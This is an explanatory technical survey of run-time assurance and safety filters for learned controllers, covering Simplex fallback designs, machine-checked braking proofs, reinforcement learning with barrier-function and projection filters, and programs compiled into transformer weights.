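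The team flew 14 test scenarios in five flights. Guardrails enforced limits on g-force, minimum and maximum altitudes, and a geofence (a map boundary the aircraft may not cross). The pilot deliberately tried to break these limits, and Guardrails kept the aircraft within them in every test. Because the pilot provoked the takeovers, the five flights tested the mechanism more thoroughly than many hours of routine flying would have. They do not give a failure rate for ordinary use, and a learned controller may approach the limits in ways a test pilot would not think to try.

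### Two neural networks with a fallback

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* describes two machines controlled by neural networks, a pendulum and a rover. In both, the network and the fallback controller share one chip, which a program called a hypervisor divides into two isolated virtual machines. The network runs in one, and the fallback controller and the switching logic run in the other. Only this second virtual machine can access the motors, so the switching logic can check every command.

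The pendulum is a rod that swings freely at the end of a motor-driven arm, and the controller must keep it upright. The network has 769 parameters, and an evolutionary algorithm trained it in simulation. The fallback is a standard linear controller whose recoverable region is an ellipsoid, the set of states where xᵀPx < 1. It takes over when xᵀPx reaches 1 and hands control back once the value falls below 0.1. The switching logic also checks for late commands from the network's side. In the demonstration, a push unsettled the rod and the network drove it towards instability. The fallback controller steadied the rod and returned control to the network.

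The safety proof needs the switching logic to predict the next state, but the experimenters' version tests only the present one, so a bad command could in principle carry the rod beyond recovery before the next check. They skipped the prediction because computing time was short and the ellipsoid is much smaller than the true recoverable region, and they never saw such a failure. They also simulated the fallback from points all over the ellipsoid's edge, varying the model's parameters by 5%, and it recovered every time. That is good evidence, but as they point out, sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee. The slowest of 10,000 measured cycles took 3.976 milliseconds, just under the 4-millisecond limit.

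The rover drives down a corridor about 20 metres long with two turns. A laser scanner measures the distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and at 45 degrees to each side. The network turns these three distances into a speed and a turning rate. It learned this in simulation by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. As the rover nears an obstacle, the fallback controller limits its speed to 1.5 metres per second and then to 1, and finally stops it until a person allows it to continue.

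Nobody proved that these limits prevent collisions. The rover's wheels slip on the corridor floor, so the experimenters found suitable distances by trial and checked them by driving the rover at a wall at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second. In an ordinary run, the fallback never intervened. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the fallback triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond scanner cycle. In a simulated cyberattack, the experimenters doubled the network's output, so it could command 2 metres per second instead of 1. The rover weaved and the fallback slowed it several times, but it reached the end without an emergency stop.

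The side zones gave less protection than the front zone. The experimenters kept them small because the corridor is only two metres wide and larger zones would have caused many needless stops. They justified the small size by arguing that the network cannot command more than 1 metre per second. But that makes the fallback's safety depend on the network, which a Simplex design should avoid. The simulated attack removed this speed limit, and a single successful run is weak evidence that the small zones are still large enough.

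Both case studies are demonstrations and give no takeover rate. On Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot, it was about one per run.

### Cars and NASA's machine-checked braking example

Hobbs and colleagues list road vehicles among the existing uses of run-time assurance. One example is automatic emergency braking, where the human driver acts as the high-performance controller. A fallback for a learned driver has a harder task than Auto GCAS, which can usually pull an F-16 up into empty sky. A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, and one that stops in a motorway lane is still in danger. A safety proof for such a car must therefore include assumptions about how other people drive.

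Slagel, White and colleagues, in *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, leave other traffic out and prove a simpler case completely. They work at NASA and wrote the Simplex architecture in a form that the proof assistant PVS can check. The fallback must be in control whenever a condition M fails, and a monitor checks M at least every τ seconds. Their general theorem says that the system is always safe if an engineer can find a handover condition G and prove three things:

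1. The system starts in a safe state in which M or G holds.
2. From any safe state, whatever the untrusted controller does while the monitor is running, the system stays safe, and if M fails, G holds.
3. From any state where G holds, the fallback controller keeps the system safe.

G serves as the recoverable region. The engineer has to prove these three facts for each new system, but PVS has already checked the argument that combines them. The untrusted controller can be a neural network that nobody has analysed, as long as its effect on the plant has a known limit.

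In one example, a car starts from rest and must not pass a point L metres ahead. The untrusted controller can accelerate at up to A metres per second squared, and the fallback brakes at the same rate. A car that accelerates at the maximum rate for the first half of the distance needs the whole second half to stop, so the fallback must be in control by the halfway point. The car reaches that point at a speed of at most √(AL) metres per second, after at least √(L/A) seconds. With L = 100 and A = 4, these are 20 metres per second and 5 seconds. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the fallback has to take over at about 48 metres, because the car could cover the remaining 2 metres before the next check.

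Slagel and colleagues discovered the limit on the time between checks while trying to complete the proof. An engineer who tested the design only with a fast monitor might never notice the limit. The switching rule is cautious. The fallback would take over at the same 48 metres even if the car were travelling at 5 metres per second and could stop in about three metres.

In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, the same team applied the method to three drone problems, which were following another drone, sidestepping an oncoming one, and staying inside a circular airspace. Each proof treats the untrusted main controller as a black box. For the sidestep, the monitor must check more often than every √(2D/A) seconds, where D is the required separation and A the sideways acceleration. This is the time the drone needs to move sideways by D. With D = 25 metres and A =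 2 m/s², it is 5 seconds. The team also proved that the sidestep can bring the drone back to a state in which the main controller may resume. All of these vehicles are modelled as sets of equations, and the proofs cover every case that the equations allow. Slagel and colleagues do not address the many difficulties of putting run-time assurance into an industrial system.

### Aviation standards

ASTM International publishes a standard practice, F3269, for using run-time assurance to bound the behaviour of aircraft systems that contain complex functions. Slagel and colleagues cite the 2021 edition, F3269-21, and preliminary recommendations that NASA published in 2023. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* describes F3269-21 and its predecessor as the first recommendations for certifying run-time assurance. It argues that run-time assurance is the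 most likely way to get advanced controllers certified until engineers can prove enough about neural-network controllers directly.

This would move much of the burden of proof from the learned controller to the monitor and the fallback. Hobbs and colleagues warn against moving all of it. They want engineers to have some confidence in the main controller too, and to treat run-time assurance as an addition to it. An aircraft whose fallback constantly takes over cannot do its job, and the fallback's assumptions have to hold at every takeover.

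### How much a safety record can show

AFRL estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of F-16 deaths from flying into the ground, but there have been too few saves so far to confirm this. If the system had faced 12 independent emergencies and never failed, we could say with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than 22% of emergencies. Supporting the 98% figure this way would take 149 saves in a row, or more than a century at about one save a year. The estimate presumably rests on other evidence, such as an analysis of past crashes.

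A false assumption can also go unnoticed through years of good service if the conditions that would expose it are rare. In December 2020 an F-16 dived into a forest in Michigan at night and its pilot died. The aircraft did not have Auto GCAS, so the crash is not a failure of that system. It did have an older program that warns the pilot when the aircraft has only enough height left for a 4 g pull-up plus a buffer. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* (2021) concluded that the pilot had become disoriented and would have received no warning from this program. The program gets its height from a radar altimeter on the aircraft's belly, which cannot track the ground when the aircraft is in an extreme attitude. According to the investigators' reconstruction, the altimeter was outside its working range for the whole dive. A second low-altitude warning depended on the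 same altimeter.

The pilot could have recovered when the aircraft was at 7,500 feet in a 45-degree dive, because an immediate 7 g pull-up would have used about 2,000 feet. The warning program may have calculated correctly on every flight, but it relied on a valid height reading, and a disoriented pilot is especially likely to put the aircraft into an attitude where none is available. It is unclear whether Auto GCAS would have saved him, because it combines GPS data with its terrain map, and this aircraft's GPS receiver was not tracking any satellites.

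A safety record depends partly on who was flying, unlike a proof that treats the main controller as a black box. Auto GCAS's record comes from flights by human pilots, who are in danger of hitting the ground about once a year across the whole fleet. A learned controller might fly low because that route is shortest, and so spend hours at a time at the edge of the recoverable region, where a small error in the terrain map could cause a crash.

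## What does a policy learn when a verified filter corrects its actions?

When a controller trains with a safety filter and proposes an unsafe action, the filter substitutes a different one, and the reward reflects the filter's action. This doesn't affect the plant's safety as long as the filter works and its assumptions hold, but it does affect how well the controller learns its task and how the controller behaves if the filter is missing or wrong.

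### Shields, barrier functions and projection

Researchers use "shield" for several mechanisms that restrict a learner to safe actions. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) separate preemptive shielding, which removes unsafe actions before the policy chooses, from run-time assurance, which corrects the policy's choice if necessary. Removing actions in advance suits a policy that picks from a short list, but a motor torque can take any value in a range, so filters for physical machines mostly correct the action afterwards.

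Handing over to a fallback controller is the bluntest correction. A filter can instead change the proposed action only as much as safety requires, and many such filters use a control barrier function. This function h gives every state a number, which is zero or more inside the safe set and negative outside it. If x is the present state and x′ the next one, the filter accepts an action only if

h(x′) ≥ (1 − η) · h(x),

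where η is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If h is not negative now, it will not be negative at the next step either. A small η makes the plant approach the boundary slowly.

The car from the Simplex example is travelling at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. Here h is the gap to the wall minus the stopping distance. With a check every 0.1 seconds and η = 0.1, h may shrink by at most a tenth of its current value per check. At 60 metres from the wall, h is 20, and the car may hold its speed but not accelerate. At 50 metres it has to brake at about 2.5 metres per second squared, and at 40 metres at the full 5. The switching design would not intervene until about 43 metres, and would then brake as hard as it could.

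The condition is useful only if the plant always has some action that meets it. Proving this for every state in the safe set is much the same problem as finding a recoverable region, and just as hard.

Once a designer knows which actions are safe in a state, the filter can pick the one nearest to the proposal. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, write this closest-point projection as

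Φ(x, u) = the ũ that minimizes ½‖ũ − u‖², subject to s(x, ũ) ≤ 0.

Here u is the proposed action, and s is one or more functions whose values are all zero or less exactly when an action is safe. An action is safe if some sequence of later actions can keep the plant within its limits forever. The set of safe actions has to be convex: any weighted average of two safe actions must also be safe. Otherwise two safe actions might tie as the closest to u, and the filter would have no unique answer.

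For a single limit of the form aᵀu ≤ b, the solution is the proposal minus max(0, aᵀu − b) · a/‖a‖². With several linear limits, the problem becomes a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly.

### Inside the environment or inside the policy

The algorithms that Markgraf and colleagues study train two networks. The actor is the policy itself. The critic estimates q(x, u), the total future reward if the system takes action u in state x and follows the policy from then on. If the policy is deterministic, so that it always proposes the same action in the same state, the training program improves it with the gradient

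∇θπ(x) · ∇ᵤq(x, u).

The first factor is how the proposed action changes with the policy's weights θ, and the second is how the estimated reward changes with the action.

An engineer can add the filter in two ways. One is to treat it as part of the environment. The policy then doesn't observe the filter's corrections, and the critic learns the value of each *proposed* action. The learning algorithm needs no changes. The other is to make the filter the last layer of the policy. The critic then learns the value of each *executed* action, and the gradient has to pass back through the filter. This adds a third factor to the gradient, the filter's Jacobian ∇ᵤΦ, a matrix of how much each component of the executed action changes with each component of the proposed action.

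When the filter is part of the policy, the training program has an exact description of what the filter does. When the filter is part of the environment, the critic has to learn this from data. This is a reason to expect the policy to learn better in the first case.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable reward is the same whether the filter is treated as part of the policy or part of the environment. In both cases, the state leads to a proposal, the filter turns the proposal into a safe action, and the safe action leads to a reward and a next state. Any safe policy also has a counterpart in the filtered environment, because every safe action is the filter's output for at least one proposal.

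For some algorithms, the whole course of training is also the same. A2C, for example, uses a stochastic policy, which draws its actions at random from a distribution, and a critic that scores only states. Because the critic does not take actions as input, every weight update is identical whether the training program records the proposed action or the executed one.

Deterministic policies are different. The theorem about optimal values says where training could end up, and in practice it rarely gets there.

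### Many proposals, one result

Suppose an action has two components, u₁ and u₂, and is safe when u₁ ≤ 1. The reward is −(u₁² + u₂²), so the best action is (0, 0), which is well inside the safe set. The task lasts one step, so an action's value is just its reward. The policy proposes (3, 0.5) and the filter executes (1, 0.5).

With the filter in the policy, the training program first works out how the reward changes around the executed action. The gradient there is (−2, −1), which means that both components should fall. It then multiplies this by the filter's Jacobian. Raising or lowering u₁ slightly from 3 leaves the executed action at 1, while a change in u₂ passes straight through, so the Jacobian is diag(0, 1):

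diag(0, 1) · (−2, −1) = (0, −1).

The correction to u₁ has vanished. If training continues, u₂ falls to 0 and u₁ stays at 3. The filter then executes (1, 0), which earns a reward of −1, although a reward of 0 was available.

When the filter is part of the environment, the critic learns the value of proposals. For any proposal with u₁ above 1, that value is −(1 + u₂²), which does not depend on u₁. A perfect critic is therefore flat in the u₁ direction, and the gradient is again (0, −1).

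Markgraf and colleagues call the underlying effect action aliasing. The filter sends every unsafe action that lies straight out from a point on the safe set's boundary to that point. The proposals (1.1, 0.5), (3, 0.5) and (300, 0.5) all produce the same next state and reward, so the learner cannot tell a slightly unsafe proposal from one far outside the safe set. The problem is worse at a corner of the set, where the filter sends a whole wedge of proposals to a single action and the gradient disappears in more than one direction.

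Lin, Hung and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping from Zero Gradient*, describe the version of this problem in which the filter is inside the policy. In their example, a network's output must not be negative, so the projection replaces negative outputs with zero. Whenever the raw output is negative, small changes to the network's weights have no effect on the action. Lin and colleagues expect the problem to be worst early in training, when the network's outputs are likely to be far outside the safe set.

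Although the gradient is the same in both halves of the example, the two arrangements are not affected equally in practice. The Jacobian of a projection always lacks the outward direction, however training has gone, whereas a critic is flat only if it is accurate. A neural network critic usually rounds off the sharp bend at the boundary, so it has some slope where it should be flat, and that slope may happen to point towards the safe set. Markgraf and colleagues therefore expect aliasing to do more harm when the filter is inside the policy, even though that arrangement uses better information.

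They show both failures on a small simulated quadrotor, a drone with independently controlled rotors. They froze its state, trained a critic for that state, and took 50 steps of policy improvement. With no filter, the policy reached the best action, which was also safe. With a filter in the environment, the policy's action never entered the safe set, and the corrected action was not the best one. With the filter in the policy, the action moved along the safe set's boundary but not inward.

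### Restoring the signal

The usual remedy is to penalize the policy when the filter corrects it. The penalty can be w times the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. In the example, this is w(u₁ − 1)² when u₁ is above 1, and its gradient pushes u₁ down at a rate of 2w(u₁ − 1). At u₁ = 3 with w = 0.5, the rate is 2.

But the push weakens as the proposal gets closer to the boundary. With steps of size 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining distance:

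| | Proposal at the start | Proposal after 50 steps | Executed action | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | (3, 0.5) | (3.00, 0.00) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Penalty with w = 0.5 | (3, 0.5) | (1.01, 0.00) | (1, 0) | −1 |
| Best safe action | | | (0, 0) | 0 |

The penalty has fixed the proposal without improving the result. If u₁ dropped below 1, the filter would stop interfering and the ordinary reward would pull u₁ the rest of the way to 0. But u₁ stalls at 1, because the penalty no longer pushes it at the boundary and the reward has no influence until it crosses. A large step or random exploration could carry it across.

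Markgraf and colleagues find this limitation in a remedy they call the per-sample loss, which adds the squared distance directly to the training objective at each step. If the penalty is instead part of the reward, the critic estimates the future penalties an action will lead to. An action on the boundary may incur no penalty now but bring the plant to a state where the next few proposals will need correcting. Those later penalties push the policy further inside the boundary. The one-step example has no later steps, so an exact critic would leave the policy at the boundary there too.

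A reward penalty does not help when the filter is inside the policy, because the gradient still has to pass through the same deficient Jacobian. For this case, Markgraf and colleagues propose a second critic that estimates only future penalties and takes the raw proposal as its input, so its gradient bypasses the filter. In their illustrations, training with this penalty critic moved the policy into the interior of the safe set, while the per-sample loss moved it only to the edge.

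Lin and colleagues avoid differentiating the filter. Their method starts from a safe action and finds the safe action that lies furthest in the direction of the critic's gradient. It then moves part of the way there and trains the network to output the result. Suppose that in the example both components must also lie between −4 and 4. From (1, 0.5), with gradient (−2, −1), the furthest safe action is (−4, −4). Moving a tenth of the way gives (0.5, 0.05), so the network trains towards a target inside the safe set. This is the Frank-Wolfe method, an optimization technique from 1956. Lin and colleagues prove that it converges when the policy is a table with one entry per state, and report that the neural version clearly outperformed projection-based methods on various control tasks.

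### How much the remedies help

Markgraf and colleagues compared the arrangements on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, hovering a quadrotor, steering a point around obstacles to a goal, and running a building's battery and heat pump cheaply while keeping the rooms comfortable. The table gives the average total reward with TD3, an algorithm that trains deterministic policies. Values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, the table shows the result with the best of four penalty weights.

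| Task | Filter in environment | with reward penalty | Filter in policy | with per-sample loss | with penalty critic | Training time, filter in policy ÷ in environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 | 6.0 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 | 12.0 |
| Obstacles | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 | 3.6 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 | 12.3 |

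Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy did clearly worse on three of the four tasks, largely because several training runs never converged. With a remedy, it matched or beat the other arrangement but took several times as much computation. Each average comes from seven training runs, and results vary a lot between runs and test episodes. On the obstacle task, the standard deviations are around 20, so small differences between columns mean little. Picking the best weight after seeing the results also makes the remedies look better than they are.

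The per-sample loss beat the penalty critic only on the obstacle task. In that task, an obstacle always lies between the start and the goal, so the best safe action is usually on the safety boundary, which is where the per-sample loss stops correcting the policy. On the other tasks, actions that improve performance mostly improve safety too.

The size of the penalty matters as much as the choice of remedy. On the building task, a reward penalty with w = 1 reduced the filter's corrections from about 17 per episode to none, but the reward fell from −16.1 to −23.1 because the policy had learned to stay too far from the limits. The same weight evidently disrupted learning on the obstacle task with A2C, where corrections rose from 57 to 100 and the reward fell from −19.5 to −50.2.

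### Filters that use a learned model

All of this assumes that the filter correctly identifies safe actions. Many plants have no exact model, so engineers fit one to data. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (Kushwaha and Biron, 2026) studies a filter that uses a fitted model on ten simulated tasks.

The Koopman model replaces the state with a longer list of features, z, chosen so that the next z is approximately Az + Bu, a linear function of the current z and the action u. If the barrier function is linear in z, the barrier condition becomes a linear limit on the action, and the filter is again a small quadratic program, which took at most 180 microseconds to solve. Because the model is only approximate, the filter tightens the barrier condition slightly, by a safety margin ρ. When no available action meets the tightened condition, the filter allows a shortfall and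 keeps it as small as possible.

The barrier condition is therefore guaranteed to hold for one step if there is no shortfall and the model's error is no larger than ρ.

Kushwaha and Biron put the filter in the environment, which Markgraf and colleagues found less harmful to learning. But on CartPole, where a cart has to balance a pole, 4 of 10 training runs never learned the task, ending with rewards between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the rest. In one stalled run, the filter mapped 55% of the action range to a single action. The critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the entire range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run, so the policy had almost nothing to learn from. Smoothing by the critic therefore doesn't help if its estimate becomes flat across all actions early in training.

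Penalizing corrections with a weight of 0.3 rescued all four runs, while a weight of 1 only partly rescued one of them. Training the critic on executed actions was less reliable. Even with the penalty, one run in ten stalled, and in 92% of its episodes that policy broke a limit the filter was meant to enforce.

### Why the safety margins failed

Kushwaha and Biron first set the margin ρ in the usual way, by collecting data with one policy and choosing ρ large enough to cover 95% of the model's errors on that data. The same margin covered far fewer of the model's errors on the policies that training produced. Median coverage was 31% on one quadrotor task, and coverage was 3% or lower for some policies on other tasks.

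The fault was in the data, because the policy that collected it added so little random noise to its actions that the state explained about 97% of their variation. Suppose a plant obeys x′ = x + u and the collecting policy always plays u = −0.5x. Then x′ = 0.5x throughout the data, and the model x′ = −u fits perfectly even though it has the wrong sign for the action's effect. Something similar happened with the quadrotor. The model's estimates of how strongly each of the four motors lifts it were off by 37%, 352%, 92% and −238%, which gave the last motor the wrong sign. The model was accurate as long as actions resembled those of the collecting policy, but training produces policies that act differently.

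Enlarging the margin did not solve this. When Kushwaha and Biron recalculated ρ from a trained policy's own episodes, the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13 and used up much of the motors' capacity. Adding more noise during data collection worked much better and raised median coverage on the quadrotor tasks to between 88% and 96%. Coverage reached only 64% and 53% on two simulated running robots, probably because the model's features cannot represent feet hitting the ground.

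Low coverage is dangerous only near a limit. A policy that stays well away from its limits can be safe even with a poor model, because the filter has nothing to correct. The quadrotor policies were close to a limit in at most 3% of steps, compared with 69% and 99% for the running robots.

An accurate model would not have prevented every failure. When the quadrotor was 5% heavier than in training, the filtered policies fell below the minimum altitude in every episode of the three-dimensional tasks. This still happened when Kushwaha and Biron gave the filter the simulator's equations for the original weight. The motors could vary their thrust by only 10% around the level needed to hover, and the extra weight used half of that margin. In another task, a robot in a corridor had to turn before it could move away from a wall. The filter checked only one step ahead, and 26% of episodes were unsafe.

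The filter also protects only the limits written into it. On the three-dimensional tracking task, policies with the filter never broke a protected limit in the main tests, but they broke other limits, such as speed and tilt, in 12.6% of steps, compared with 12.2% for policies with no filter.

### Certifying the whole loop

A margin has to cover errors that depend on the policy, whose behaviour depends in turn on the margin. Kushwaha and Biron avoided this circularity by testing the finished policy, filter and margin together. Before collecting any test data, they fixed a list of margins, from eight times the calibrated value down to zero. They ran 300 fresh episodes with the first margin and counted the unsafe ones. A margin passed if a system with a true risk of 5% per episode would have so few unsafe episodes at most 5% of the time, which allows up to 8 in 300. They worked down the list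 until a margin failed, and kept the last one that had passed.

The procedure can certify a system whose true risk is above 5% only if it passes the first margin on the list with a risk that high, and the chance of that is at most 5%. This holds however bad the filter's model is. Testing all the margins and then picking the best-looking one would not give the same assurance.

Of 80 policies trained with the filter, 68 received a certificate. None of them exceeded 5% in another 200 episodes, and the worst reached 4%. The method also works for policies trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed as they were, and 114 passed once Kushwaha and Biron added the filter and adjusted its margin.

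Making the running robots safe greatly reduced their scores. One set of policies scored 2,546 with the original margin and 318 with the certified one, mostly because the robots move slowly with the certified margin.

This test gives much weaker assurance than a proof. It allows up to one unsafe episode in twenty and applies only to the starting conditions and environment tested. Unlike the assurance from a Simplex proof, it no longer holds once anyone trains the policy further. However, the test covers errors in the filter's model that a proof would have to assume are absent.

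### Does the policy come to depend on the filter?

A filtered system can be safe even if its policy would fail within seconds on its own. In one of Hamilton and colleagues' experiments, a set of policies running with a filter kept a pendulum within its limits for all 200 steps of every test. Without the filter, the same policies lasted 65 steps on average. Anyone who claims that a trained system is safe therefore has to specify whether they mean the filtered system or the policy alone.

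A policy that depends on the filter does not weaken a guarantee that rests on the filter alone, but it provides no backup protection when one of the filter's assumptions fails.

Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 policies on a pendulum and on two versions of a spacecraft docking task, with four kinds of filter and ten random starting points for each set-up. They tested every policy 100 times with the filter and 100 times without it. They call a policy dependent if its performance drops sharply when the filter is off. Some policies became dependent and others did not, even within a single set-up, where they differed only in their random starting point.

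In the two-dimensional docking task with one type of switching filter, policies trained without a penalty for corrections docked successfully in 92% of tests with the filter and 34% without it. Policies trained with the penalty succeeded in 73% of tests with the filter and 46% without it. The pendulum policies from the same comparison succeeded in every test, with or without the filter.

A policy can depend on its filter, however, even if its success rate barely drops without it. With a different switching filter on the same docking task, policies trained without a penalty for corrections docked in 85% of tests with the filter on and 83% with it off. With the filter off, they broke the speed limits in about 155 of the 230 steps of an average run, while policies trained with neither a filter nor a penalty broke them in about half of their steps. The policies trained with the filter had learned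 to dock but not to stay within the limits. Adding a penalty for corrections during training reduced the average to about one violation in 700 steps.

Policies trained without a filter, but with a penalty for breaking the limits, did about as well. Hamilton and colleagues rank this set-up as the most effective overall, and recommend a filter with a penalty when the learner must stay safe during training. They advise against replacing the proposed action with the corrected one in the training data. The pendulum policies that lasted 65 steps had learned from data altered this way, using an algorithm called PPO. With another algorithm, SAC, the replacement did no harm on the pendulum.

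In a more recent comparison of this kind, part of their certification tests, Kushwaha and Biron switched off the filter for policies that had trained with both the filter and the penalty on corrections. The table shows the percentage of episodes in which a policy broke a protected limit. The last two columns are for policies that never had a filter, from a separate set of test episodes.

| Task | Trained with filter, filter on | Trained with filter, filter off | Never had a filter | Never had a filter, penalty for violations |
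|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, balancing | 0.0 | 29.5 | 32.4 | 6.0 |
| CartPole, tracking | 0.0 | 15.3 | 58.0 | 1.2 |
| Quadrotor 2D, tracking | 0.4 | 2.1 | 39.2 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor 3D, balancing | 0.0 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Quadrotor 3D, tracking | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

The quadrotor policies had learned to respect the limits themselves, and the filter was only a backup. The CartPole policies relied on the filter. They looked as safe as the quadrotor policies with it on, but without it they were hardly safer than policies that had never had one. The algorithm also makes a difference. When policies were trained with PPO instead of SAC, and with no penalty on corrections, switching off the filter raised the unsafe share on the two-dimensional tracking task from 7% to 37%.

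A third study appears to address the same question. In *Learning When to Act*, Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues (2026) trained policies that choose both an action and how long to wait before the next one. A fallback controller, or shield, takes over when the predicted next state is unsafe. Longer waits save computing and communication. Without the shield and its penalty, the average wait fell from 0.385 to 0.266 seconds on a pendulum and from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds on CartPole, and a quadrotor drifted about three times as far from its target.

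The comparison appears to be between policies trained with the shield and policies trained without it. If so, it shows that the shield helped the policies learn, but not whether they could manage without it after training. The best shielded policies triggered the shield in at most 2% of steps, which suggests they relied on it little. But a single override can prevent a crash, so only a test with the shield off would show whether they still need it.

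In one of Haroon and colleagues' cases, a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the mathematical check on the fallback controller failed, so nobody had shown that it would stabilize the aircraft if it took over. The trained policy never triggered the fallback in testing, even with the aircraft's mass 30% higher or lower than in training. The system was safe in those tests because of what the policy had learned, but there was no safety proof for either the policy or the fallback controller.

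Results in this field deserve some caution. Hamilton and colleagues tried to replicate published comparisons and found that the safe-learning methods had often had easier starting conditions or more careful tuning than the methods they were compared with. Under equal conditions, almost all of the reported advantages disappeared. Kushwaha and Biron withdrew several of their own claims, including a 96.8% reduction in violations, after discovering that the benchmark software had started about two-thirds of the three-dimensional quadrotor episodes outside the permitted angles.

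The penalty size needed to keep a policy from depending on the filter is still unknown. Hamilton and colleagues left the question for later work. Kushwaha and Biron chose a weight of 0.3 because it fixed the stalled runs on CartPole, but their policies still needed the filter most in that environment.

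## How can an exact program be built into a neural network's weights?

A compiled module runs inside the learned network, unlike a fallback controller or a safety filter. An engineer or a compiler calculates the module's weights, instead of training them, so that some of the network's layers carry out a chosen program.

Most such modules are for transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single digits, and gives each token a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to them. The attention part of a layer copies numbers from one token's vector to another's. The feed-forward part calculates new numbers from those already in a token's vector. After the last layer, the network turns the final vector into a score for every possible next token, picks one, adds it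 to the text and repeats the process.

### A program compiled by hand

In 2021 Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav described RASP, a small programming language whose operations match what a transformer's layers can do. Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates RASP programs into weights. It gives each variable in the program its own direction in the vector, which in the simplest case is a single slot in the list. Lindner and colleagues wanted networks whose workings they knew in advance, so they could test methods for interpreting trained networks.

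A program that adds each digit to the one before it is small enough to compile by hand. Given "7 5", it should produce 12 at the second digit, as a carry of 1 and a units digit of 2. Each vector needs a slot for the token's digit, some slots that mark its position, and empty slots for the previous digit, the carry and the units. A start marker with the value 0 is added to the first digit, which has no digit before it.

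Attention fetches the previous digit. It scores every token the current token can attend to and gives each a share proportional to e^score. We choose the weights so that the token one place back scores 20 and all others score 0. The 7 then gets all but about four billionths of the total, so the network writes almost exactly 7 into the slot for the previous digit.

The feed-forward part then works with the sum z of the two digits. It needs a way to decide whether z is at least 10. Chawla and Dhiman (2026), in *LM²*, give a formula for such decisions that uses only the function relu, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with 0. For our program it becomes:

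- carry = relu(z − 9) − relu(z − 10)
- units = z − 10 × carry

With z = 12, the carry is 3 − 2 = 1 and the units digit is 2. With z = 9, both terms are 0 and there is no carry. Three neurons are enough, one each for relu(z), relu(z − 9) and relu(z − 10). The vector at the second digit changes like this:

| Slot | At the start | After attention | After the feed-forward part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit | 5 | 5 | 5 |
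| Previous digit | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Carry | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Units | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The copied 7 is too small by about 0.00000002. That hardly matters here, but the carry formula can amplify errors. If z is 9.001 when it should be 9, the carry comes out as 0.001 and the units as 8.991. The error has grown ninefold, and errors like this would soon build up in a long program. Putting the step between two whole numbers fixes this. The expression relu(2z − 18.5) − relu(2z − 19.5) is exactly 0 for any z up to 9.25 and exactly 1 from 9.75 upwards, so the carry is right as long as z is off by no more than a quarter.

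Anyone can verify this module completely by running it on all 100 pairs of digits. Larger programs have far too many inputs to check this way.

### Programs that loop

A stack of layers performs a fixed number of steps, so a program that may run for longer has to reuse its layers. In 2023, Giannou and colleagues showed in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers* that a fixed number of layers, applied in a loop, can emulate a simple computer. The input sequence holds the instructions and the memory. ALTA, a compiler that Shaw and colleagues published in 2024, also allows loops by applying the same layers repeatedly.

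*Loom* (Turkcan, 2026) runs compiled C programs this way. Its eight layers implement 22 kinds of instruction, and each pass through them executes one instruction. The machine's whole state is a table of 155 by 1,024 numbers, so each step takes the same amount of computation however long the program has been running.

In March 2026, the AI company Percepta presented a different approach with a transformer that runs WebAssembly (Tzamos 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). WebAssembly is a simple instruction set into which compilers can translate C. The transformer's weights hold a WebAssembly interpreter, so they stay the same for every program. The prompt contains the program as tokens, and the transformer then writes out the program's execution. To add 3 and 5, it writes tokens that put 3 and then 5 on a stack, replace both with 8, and halt. Each instruction takes at most five tokens.

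A transformer cannot change a token it has already written, so it has no memory to overwrite. To read a variable, it has to look back to the step that last stored it. Tzamos does this with attention heads that use only two numbers per key. A value stored at address j gets the key (2j, −j²), and a search for address i uses the query (i, 1). Multiplying matching entries and adding gives the score

2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²,

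which is highest when j = i. In a search for address 5, the entries for addresses 4, 5 and 6 score 24, 25 and 24. The head takes the top entry outright instead of sharing its attention. Other heads give every earlier token an equal share, which yields an average. Multiplying that by the number of tokens gives a running total, and the interpreter uses such totals to track its place in the program and the height of the stack.

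Two-number keys also make long programs practical to run. An ordinary attention head compares its query with every earlier token, so each step takes more computation than the last. When the keys are points in a plane, the key that best matches the query always lies on their convex hull, the outline of the whole set. A decoder that keeps the hull's points in order can find this key in a number of comparisons that grows only with the logarithm of the number of tokens, roughly 20 after a million tokens.

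The published network has only seven layers and uses vectors of 36 numbers. It has about 64,000 weights, not counting the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Tzamos reports speeds of more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor. A compiled Sudoku solver running inside the transformer solved a famously hard puzzle in under three minutes.

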